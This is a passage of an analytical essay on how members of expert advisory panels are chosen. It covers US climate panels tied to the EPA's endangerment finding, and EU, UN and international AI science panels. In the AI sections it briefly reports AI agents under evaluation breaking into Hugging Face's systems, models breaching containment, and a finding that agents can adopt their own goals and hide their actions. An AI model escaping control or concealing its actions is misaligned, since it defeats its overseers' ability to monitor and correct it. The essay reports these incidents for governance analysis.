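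The members agreed to write the report only if no official edited it, and they said afterwards that the department had kept its word. But officials did shape the question the report addressed. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails that the government had to release. In one, from April 2025, a political appointee told the members to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding. Another email that month gave them the most important clauses of the Clean Air Act, to help with "targeting your work".

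Zhang reported that the group concluded carbon dioxide's warming effect seemed to do less economic harm than most people think, and that strong efforts to cut emissions might be misdirected. Wright, who holds a similar view, told the Washington Examiner that climate change was real but "not even remotely close to the world's greatest problem". He could get a report he agreed with while keeping his promise not to edit it.

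Department staff reviewed a draft, and Judith Curry, one of the five, said this led to "fairly minor changes". The department invited public comment only after it had published the report in July, and by then the EPA had cited it 22 times in its proposal. More than 85 scientists contributed to a line-by-line rebuttal. The American Meteorological Society said that five people could not cover the range of expertise the subject needed and that the report cherry-picked data. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose research the group cited, gave an example in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind EPA*. The group reported her finding that some crops grow faster in air rich in carbon dioxide, but left out her finding that wheat and rice grown at double the usual level contained about 10 per cent less protein.

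### The Academies' fast-track committee

The National Academies announced their own review on 7 August 2025, nine days after the EPA's proposal, and published it 41 days later. No federal agency had asked for it. The Academies paid for the study from two of their endowments and also chose the panel's members.

Several members had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, or on the US government's National Climate Assessment, which helped them finish quickly. Three had worked for the oil and gas industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’*. The committee considered more than 200 public comments, and more than a dozen outside experts reviewed its draft. It concluded that the evidence of current and future harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond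 scientific dispute" and that later research had settled much of what was uncertain in 2009.

Drew Shindell, a climate scientist on the committee, said the members had not disagreed about the overall conclusions. The strength of the evidence could explain this, but so could the way the Academies chose the members. In a letter to the Academies, Comer (2026) quoted an internal request for funds, under which the committee would leave out anyone who had "publicly taken strong positions" that might look politically driven. That rule would probably have excluded the best-known sceptics and campaigners.

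### The lawsuit over the department's group

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. They argued that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act by working in secret and by choosing members with only one point of view. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Wright disbanded the group by letter on 3 September, eight days before the first hearing. The department did not retract the report, and Curry said the five were still working independently and planned to revise it.

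The department argued that the Act did not apply because officials had assembled the group only to exchange facts or information. Young rejected this on 17 September, the day the Academies published their study. He reasoned that the exemption suits loose gatherings, such as a 1970s White House programme that brought in new people every two weeks. The Climate Working Group, by contrast, had a fixed membership and wrote a report urging a new approach to climate policy. Young considered the report plainly to be advice, and wrote that arguing otherwise "borders on sophistry". But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, because the plaintiffs could challenge the EPA's final decision later.

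In December he ordered the government to hand over the records, and in January 2026 he made it release more of what it was withholding, including the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. The records indicate that the group met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*.

On 30 January Young ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the department had violated the Act, including its requirement of fair balance. Young did not measure the members' opinions against any standard. Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*, citing the judgment, reports that the department had not denied the specific violations, so the department lost on all of them once its claim to an exemption failed. If a department argued that its panel was balanced, the court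 would face the harder question of how to judge the members' viewpoints, which other judges had avoided.

The plaintiffs won little beyond the records. Young held that releasing them had remedied the harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. The climate group had no members left to suspend, whereas Judge Murphy could suspend the vaccine committee's new members and their votes. The climate group's report was still on government websites on the day of the judgment.

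### What the EPA relied on

The EPA's final rule, published on 18 February 2026, relied on neither panel. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) argued that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. In a footnote, the agency said it was not using the department's report for any part of its decision "in light of concerns raised by some commenters." It called the Academies' report "not pertinent" because the rule rested on what the law allowed.

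The rule still depended partly on science. The EPA argued that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would affect global temperature and sea level too little to matter. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that this is a scientific claim. The EPA based it on climate modelling and noted that the Academies had encouraged development of the models it used.

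The Academies' report may have influenced the rule even though the EPA set the report aside. The July 2025 proposal had included a scientific argument against the 2009 finding, which relied heavily on the working group's draft, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. The EPA dropped that argument. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes the Academies' report as the most powerful of the critiques that the agency received. But the lawsuit and the 85 scientists' rebuttal also put pressure on the EPA to drop the scientific argument, and the legal argument had been available from the start. In April 2025 a member of the working group had circulated an essay on why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper". The EPA still rescinded the finding, so the Academies' report changed at most the agency's reasons.

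When Inside Climate News asked about the working group, the EPA denied having had any dealings with it. The emails suggest some contact between the EPA and the Energy Department, since a department official wrote that the EPA's team had asked for the report to carry the department's brand. The official's account is second-hand, and Young was not persuaded by the case against the EPA.

### The House inquiries

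James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating the Academies on 3 September 2025, two weeks before they published their climate study. *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (House Oversight Committee, 2025) sets out his objection that Congress created the National Academy of Sciences to advise the government at its request, and nobody in government had requested this study. Comer also suspected that the Academies had decided the result in advance, that private donors with radical views were behind the study, and that members were partisan and had not disclosed conflicts of interest as the Federal Advisory Committee Act required.

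At the report's launch, speakers answered that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the Academies' input, that endowment money protected the study's independence, and that the study had to be done quickly to meet the EPA's comment deadline. Comer's appeal to the Advisory Committee Act is also doubtful, because that law's section on the Academies governs advice from committees that a federal agency has commissioned, and his main complaint was that no agency had commissioned this one.

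In April 2026 the Republican leaders of the House Science Committee opened their own inquiry into the formation, funding and speed of the Academies' committee. They also questioned why the Academies are exempt from many of the Act's requirements when campaigners were using the Act against other reports on the endangerment finding. This is a fair question about the law, because the department broke the Act by holding closed meetings, while the Academies may close their deliberations. In a letter about a different climate study, the same leaders objected that a financial conflict can disqualify a member, but the Academies need only disclose professional or legal affiliations. Inside Climate News reported that the three leaders had together received nearly $550,000 in donations from the oil and gas industry. The Academies declined to answer the outlet's questions about the charges of bias.

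They gave Comer nearly 1,500 pages of records but withheld the minutes of closed meetings in August 2025 and the staff's internal assessments of members' conflicts of interest, arguing that these were privileged deliberations and that the First Amendment protected them. In July 2026 the Science Committee rejected such claims, arguing that the privilege covers government policymaking, not the writing of a scientific study.

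Comer's second letter, of 28 August 2026, drew on the records and made more specific charges. One of them is based on a mistake. Comer wrote that the Academies had called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute" when they announced the review, which would mean they had decided the answer beforehand. But the letter's footnote cites the press release for the finished report, not the announcement of the review.

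The emails he quotes are better evidence. On 31 July 2025, a week before the launch, Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, was seeking money for the study from an endowment. She told one of its donors that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Her criticism of the department's report had a good deal of scientific support. But the academy's president normally has the final say over who sits on study committees, and she had already taken a side on the report that the new committee's work would in effect answer. The email does not show that the committee's members had made up their minds.

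Comer also wrote that several members had already publicly taken positions that matched the report's findings, and that some had undisclosed ties to organisations with a financial interest in the subject. The Academies had disclosed two financial conflicts, which they considered unavoidable. They had kept another scientist, Inez Fung, off the committee because her work on related issues raised "potential concerns of bias", but then had her review the report. This can be defended, since reviewers only comment on the text and the committee decides how to respond. It is harder to explain why Fung's record ruled her out when members who had made similar public statements were accepted. The Academies have refused to release the documents that might explain it. Comer gave them until 11 September to hand over the documents and threatened to force their release.

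The inquiries came with threats to the Academies' income. In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee urged agencies to "consider alternative means for obtaining objective scientific review". In July 2026 President Trump threatened the Academies' funding over a separate document, a climate science chapter written for a judges' reference manual. The Federal Judicial Center, which produces the manual with the Academies, had already dropped the chapter after Republican state attorneys general objected. Pielke (2026) says in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that the chapter's passages on extreme weather copied heavily from an article led by a lawyer with ties to a firm that sues oil companies. One of the chapter's listed authors had publicly disputed the claim that a lawyer ghostwrote it. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science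 chapter, will review process* that in August the Academies ordered a review of how the chapter was made and reaffirmed their support for climate science.

The Science Committee may soon lose interest in the Academies' greenhouse gas study. In a November interview, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, described plans for January that include repairing the EPA and climate science (Curwood and Doering, 2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*).

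### How much the choice of members explains

The two panels had different selectors and reached opposite conclusions, but they are a poor test of whether the selector made the difference, because there was only one panel of each kind. The department's group had about two months and a question that officials had tied to a planned repeal, while the Academies' committee had six weeks and a question that the Academies had chosen themselves. Their sponsors also wanted different things. Any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement.

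The Academies' conclusion also had more support than the department's. The UN panel's reports and the National Climate Assessment, which have hundreds of authors and go through several rounds of review, agree with the Academies that greenhouse gases are doing harm. If both panels had consisted of climate scientists picked at random, the department's group would very probably have reached a different conclusion and the Academies' committee would not. The choice of members therefore explains much more about the department's report than about the Academies'.

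Curry defended the department's report by arguing that policymakers need to know that experts disagree, and that a demand for consensus had hidden this from them. She pointed out that the American Meteorological Society's own standards call for authors with the full range of defensible views. This is a good argument for giving a sceptic a seat on a mixed panel, but not for a panel of five sceptics, where nobody has a reason to ask what a cited crop study also found about protein. It also applies to the Academies. The evidence was so strongly on one side that a sceptical member could have published a dissent without weakening the report much, and it would have been harder to accuse the Academies of stacking the committee.

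The Academies chose and paid for their own committee, so neither Wright nor the EPA could pick its members or stop its report. But nobody outside the Academies had approved the question, the funding or the members, so when Comer alleged bias, the Academies could offer only their own assurances, and they did not release the relevant files.

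## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The National Academies wrote the rules for their own climate committee, whereas the European Union's scientific panel on AI works under a public law and a detailed public regulation. However, the European Commission chose the panel's members, pays them and receives their advice.

### What the panel may do

The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its main job is to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how to test them and which ones carry systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). A systemic risk is a danger to public health, security or society that comes from a model's most advanced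 abilities and could spread widely.

The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), some members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask, for example if they suspect that a newly released model can break into company networks without human help. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to process it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes. The AI Office can also close the alert without acting.

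Members may need the developer's documents before they can make a convincing case. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can ask for them, and at least a third of the panel must support the request. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it decides that it is, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task see the documents.

The AI Office can't avoid unwelcome advice by declining to call a meeting, as the FDA can, but the panel needs the office's help to investigate a company.

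### How the Commission filled 60 seats

The European Commission opened applications to the panel on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September. The selection criteria in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) were a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of influential research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The areas included testing what models can do, cyberattacks, and measuring the computing power used in training. Applicants sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests.

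Hundreds of people applied to join the panel, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). The Commission appointed 60 of them on 1 June 2026, for renewable 24-month terms. Under the regulation, qualified applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves early.

Member states influenced the rules for choosing the panel's members but did not choose the members themselves. The regulation needed their approval, and Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, says they used this to press for national quotas. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three seats, provided that it has a qualified applicant and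 the panel still covers the expertise it needs.

Zenner thought the quotas would reduce the panel's expertise. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have somebody ready to judge the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exception. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the quotas because they would stop a few countries from dominating and still leave about half the seats open.

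The European Commission's list of members shows that all 27 EU countries have at least one seat, so the Commission did not use the exception for any of them. Seven countries have the maximum of three. Members from outside the European Economic Area hold 11 of the 12 seats the quota allowed them, so the Commission might well have chosen more of them if the quota had been higher.

The quotas probably excluded less expertise than Zenner feared, because they are based on nationality, not place of work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds the only Irish seat, is a professor at Cambridge. One of the two Lithuanians, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that announced his appointment (CAIS (2026)).

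For the same reason, the quotas still allow members to come from the same few professional circles. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The University of Cambridge counts three panel members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two more who used to belong to the centre. People who have worked together often share assumptions, though these ties don't show that the members agree with one another. No rule required the Commission to look for members who would question those assumptions.

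US law requires a fair balance of viewpoints, while the EU rules cover nationality, gender and expertise and call for each member to be impartial. The application form includes a question about whether candidates have given expert testimony or publicly defended an opinion on the subject in the past five years. The Commission therefore had some idea of its candidates' views but had no duty to balance them.

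### What the independence rule covers

The regulation bars members from having a job or contract with an AI provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call omits that qualification and bars anyone who has a job or contract with a provider.

Taken literally, the call's version would exclude almost everybody. The AI Act defines a provider as any person or organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that offers its students a chatbot it built could qualify, which would rule out its professors. Anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription would also be ruled out, because they have a contract with OpenAI. The regulation's wording avoids these results but leaves the Commission to decide which contracts matter.

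The bar applies only to current ties. Miles Brundage, one of the two American members, could join because he had left OpenAI in 2024. The bar does not mention shares, but members must declare large shareholdings, and the Commission then judges whether these holdings create a conflict of interest.

The declaration covers much more than the bar does, including jobs, consulting and research support over the past five years, patents, and the interests of close family members. The Commission must publish the declarations, and it has put them in a single document with the members' biographies. It has been more open about its panel than the National Academies were about their committee on engineered crops.

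Candidates who declare an interest can still be appointed. Under the call's guidance, Commission staff review each answer and, if they find a conflict, can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member might have to miss certain meetings, stay out of the drafting or abstain from votes. The regulation requires publication of the declarations, but not of the staff's conclusions or any restrictions. The public can therefore learn that a member has a tie to a company but may not learn what the Commission did about it. The FDA's unpublished authorisations leave a similar gap.

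An alert needs a majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote, so on the plain wording, requiring a member to abstain would have the same effect as a no vote.

### Members who test models for AI companies

Several members come from organizations that evaluate frontier AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Charlotte Stix has worked there, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. These organizations often test models with the developers' cooperation, sometimes before release.

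None of them is an AI company in the ordinary sense, so an evaluator's employee can pass the test even if the evaluator has a contract with OpenAI. The Commission appointed these members, which implies either that it looked only at contracts in a member's own name or that it did not think their employers' work would affect their judgement. The declaration form is stricter, because it covers support for the applicant's research organisation as well as for the applicant. It also counts non-monetary support, which would seem to include free access to a company's models.

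Before the members were appointed, Zenner argued that an effective panel needs evaluators who have uncovered the abilities and dangers of AI models from outside the leading companies. Many of the best people have had research grants or testing contracts from industry, which he thought acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. Without evaluators, fewer members could tell whether a company's own test results are credible.

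Before the appointments, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. If so, checking for direct contracts would miss much of this influence, and the council thought the Commission could not manage these conflicts at all. It also warned that AI companies could get the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel advising on them was not impartial.

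The panel helps develop the EU's methods for testing models, and the Commission can hire its members to carry out tests. An evaluator could also gain business if the EU adopted the kind of test it already sells or specialises in, and a rule about AI companies does not address this interest. The regulation deals with part of the problem. When the Commission hires a member to test a model, it must consider whether the work could bias the member's current task for the panel and, if so, give that task to somebody else.

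Pham-Kanter's finding about FDA panel members with exclusive ties gives Zenner some support, because an evaluator may work with several AI companies at once. But the comparison is loose, because an evaluator may depend on each company's permission to see its models. That problem involves how evaluators are governed as well as who sits on the panel.

Including the evaluators seems reasonable on a panel of 60, where a handful of people cannot win a vote on their own. They could have much more influence as rapporteurs or contributors, because the few members in those roles see the confidential documents and do the drafting. The Commission could keep them on the panel for their expertise but not appoint them to tasks that concern a company their employer works with. Publishing any such restrictions would also help.

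### A separate body for interest groups

Companies and campaign groups have their own body, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day. It has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission announced that EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards bodies. The forum advises on the AI Act in general, including technical standards and problems in applying the law.

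The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

The EU's arrangement avoids the misuse of representative seats that GAO found in US committees. A company's employee can speak for the company in the forum but cannot sit on the panel as a neutral expert in machine learning, so readers of the panel's advice do not have to work out which members are there to defend an employer.

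The panel is less separate from campaign groups, because the independence rule covers only AI providers. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the think tank and two other organisations published an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules on advanced AI in full, including by imposing fines and removing models from the market. The letter did not come from the panel, and a view on enforcement is an opinion, not a conflict of interest. An AI company might still ask why its own staff cannot join when people from groups that campaign for tougher enforcement can. A fair answer is that the company would have to pay the fine, but the Commission would be in a stronger position if it had a stated policy on balancing opinions as well as nationalities.

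### The special meeting and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel faced a serious case within months of its appointment. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The United Nations' AI panel announced a brief on the break-in in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one.

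On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. They discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that helps to improve itself. Virkkunen said publicly that day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Whether they are is partly a legal and political question, which a minister or commissioner may answer without a scientist. But five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them.

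Panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. This work was useful, but it supported an inquiry that the Commission wanted to pursue, so it is little evidence of how the Commission would treat unwelcome advice.

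The members met in person for the first time at the second regular meeting, on 23 November. The AI Office invited them to suggest topics, and they discussed the scope of their first work on subjects including testing, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control.

### When the appointer also receives the advice

The Commission keeps power over the panel after choosing its members. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The members proposed Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair, but under the regulation the Commission formally appoints them. The Commission also picks the rapporteurs and contributors, after consulting the chair.

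Members are better protected than their American counterparts. Article 68 forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The regulation allows the Commission to end the membership of anyone who resigns, loses their independence or breaches confidentiality. The call adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively", but a member dismissed on that ground alone could argue that the regulation does not allow it. The panel would also be harder to pack than the 17-member US vaccine committee was to replace, because it has 60 seats that must be filled under national quotas.

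The Commission has its own reason to want an impartial panel, because a company it punishes can challenge the decision in court. But this mainly protects companies, since the public has much less chance of contesting an alert that the AI Office has closed. The Commission may also have diplomatic reasons to close an alert. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking a global agreement on AI and hopes to work with the US Congress on it, and an alert about an American company could come at an awkward moment.

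In its 2024 comments on the draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to let a simple majority issue an alert, instead of the larger majority in the draft, and the final text did so. The Institute also asked the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert, which the final text does not require. The office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert.

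Pay also gives members a reason to follow the Commission's agenda. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. The first terms end in mid-2028. Because the regulation sets no criteria for renewal, the Commission could then, without breaking the panel's rules, decline to renew a member who had pressed for an alert that the AI Office closed.

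## International AI panels chosen by governments or by open call

The EU's scientific panel advises one regulator about one law, while two other bodies summarise the science of AI for governments in general. Governments nominate the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, but anyone could apply to join the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

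The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. As host, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The government also set up an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominate a member.

Few rules limit whom governments send to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's notice on the report, last updated in July 2025, lists 31 members, more than half of whom worked for a government or an international organisation. India chose a computer science professor, Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States chose a lawyer from its Commerce Department. According to the notice, members are also expected to promote the report's findings in their own countries.

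Panel members have little power over the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures the government wrote for the first edition. If a member thinks, for example, that a passage overstates the danger of AI escaping human control, they can comment on the draft and argue the point at a panel meeting. Bengio and the secretariat must then try to find wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides. The member can ask for a footnote or an appendix that records the disagreement, but cannot remove the passage or delay the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's part in the second edition as "technical feedback only".

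Bengio also decides the report's scope and picks its writers and senior advisers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. The secretariat advises on the choice of writers but has no vote. Britain's choice of Bengio as chair was the most important selection decision, because he made nearly all the later ones.

This arrangement stops governments from bargaining over the wording, but it makes the report's balance depend on one person's judgement. Bengio, who worries about humans losing control of AI, could have chosen only writers who agree with him. But the contributors to the 2026 edition include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that AI will spread and affect society much as earlier technologies did.

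Britain has some financial influence over the report's chair, Bengio. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on his various appointments, Kahl (2026) reports that the government awarded Mila a £720,000 contract in 2025 without competition, because Mila could employ researchers and writers who answered to the chair. The AI Security Institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, also granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for work that he leads. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board does not choose who gets grants, but it did not answer a question about members' declared interests and whether any had stepped aside.

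Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything, and a Turing Award winner with a university post is harder to pressure than most advisers. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so Britain has little reason to pressure him. But Britain, as the report's sponsor, chooses the chair, pays for much of the work and funds the chair's other projects. Kahl found no renewal of Bengio's term as chair beyond March 2026. The UK government (2025) says it will provide the secretariat until participating countries agree on a permanent international home for the report.

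### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Countries disagreed about how much governments should control the UN's panel when it was being set up. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out a compromise, an open call that gave some weight to governments' preferences. The Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for their expertise, balancing regions and sexes, and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal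 interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves rather than their governments.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on safeguards such as recusal.

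The final list had 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regions. An article in Tech Policy Press had warned that the nationality cap might shut out outstanding candidates. The cap held the United States to two members, but like the EU's quotas, it applies to nationality, not workplace. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows that eight of the 40 hold posts at American universities. Two of them, one from Senegal and one from Latvia, teach at Princeton.

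### The vote on 12 February 2026

The General Assembly often fills such posts without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

According to the UN's record of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That objection was about whether the panel should exist, so no method of choosing members could answer it. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported a second complaint, about "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members. This complaint has some merit, because the UN published its criteria but its FAQ does not explain how three offices reduced 2,600 applications to 40 names.

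Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for what the bank calls human-centric AI, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Members must serve in a personal capacity, so Neznamov may not take orders from Moscow, but he could still lose his job if he offended his state-owned employer.

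Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without rejecting the other 39. Mexico's representative, who praised the list's balance, regretted that there was a vote at all. A single vote on the whole list does make retaliation harder. If the Assembly could strike out individual names, Ukraine's allies might remove Neznamov, Russia's allies might remove someone in return, and governments would soon be bargaining over individual scientists. But a single vote also gives countries no way to remove one person, even when the objection is well founded. Governments can also still lobby for their candidates out of public view before the Secretary-General settles the list.

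Once appointed, the members are well protected because the UN does not review or approve their findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), line by line. The General Assembly can still decide whether the AI panel should continue when it reviews its digital policy in 2027, so governments that dislike the panel's reports may be able to end it.

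Neither way of choosing members kept the support of the United States. It had a nominee on the Safety Report's panel in 2025 but did not back the 2026 edition, whose nominees came from 29 countries and the three organisations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Company employees and undisclosed interests

The EU bars people who work for AI providers from its panel, but the UN resolution only asks them to disclose their employment. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

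These members may know things about current models that a professor cannot, and four votes in 40 will not decide much. Their presence is more awkward when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examines a particular company, as it did in its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, but if governments responded with strict rules for the whole industry, those rules would burden all three companies. The panel's press release on the brief does not mention whether any member stepped aside.

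Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's first report, from July 2026, included no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel.

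In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties could be anything from a past research grant to a current salary. The UN already collects declarations of interest that would show what the ties are, and it could publish them, as the European Commission did with 60 such declarations without trouble.

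The panel also started without rules for handling disagreement. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on procedures and left the members to write their own. On the day of the vote, Britain's representative urged the members to publish whatever they decided. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's report did not explain how members had resolved their differences and contained only the statement that "no member endorses every point". The Safety Report gives its chair considerable power, but it did have a published rule for recording dissent.

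### The Oxford proposal for two separate bodies

While governments were still negotiating, three researchers linked to Oxford University suggested separating the politics from the science. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, and a committee of 15 to 20 experts. Anyone could nominate an expert, the Secretary-General would draw up a slate, and the council would approve it. The committee would exclude current employees of governments or companies and people with significant consulting income from either, but former employees could serve.

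The experts would write the annual report, and the council would vote on it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. The Oxford rule would prevent a few determined governments from holding up a sentence, as they can at the IPCC, which works by consensus. Morse and colleagues argue that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. They borrowed the structure from the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a council of 36 states appoints a commission of technical experts.

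The proposal would have prevented some of the later complaints. As an employee of a state-owned bank, Neznamov, to whom Ukraine objected, could not have joined the expert committee. The four employees of technology companies would also have been barred, although each working group under the committee could have included up to three experts with ties to industry. But the rule would also have excluded Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering at Australia's national science agency, whom the panel quoted when it announced its brief on the break-in.

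The full proposal's weak point is the council's power to rewrite the report. Many governments use AI for surveillance, and 27 of them might well agree to soften a finding about it. A council that could approve the experts and add footnotes, but not change the text, would give governments a visible role without that risk. Most of what the Assembly adopted is closer to this design than to the full proposal, since governments vote on the members but not on the findings.

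### The same people on several panels

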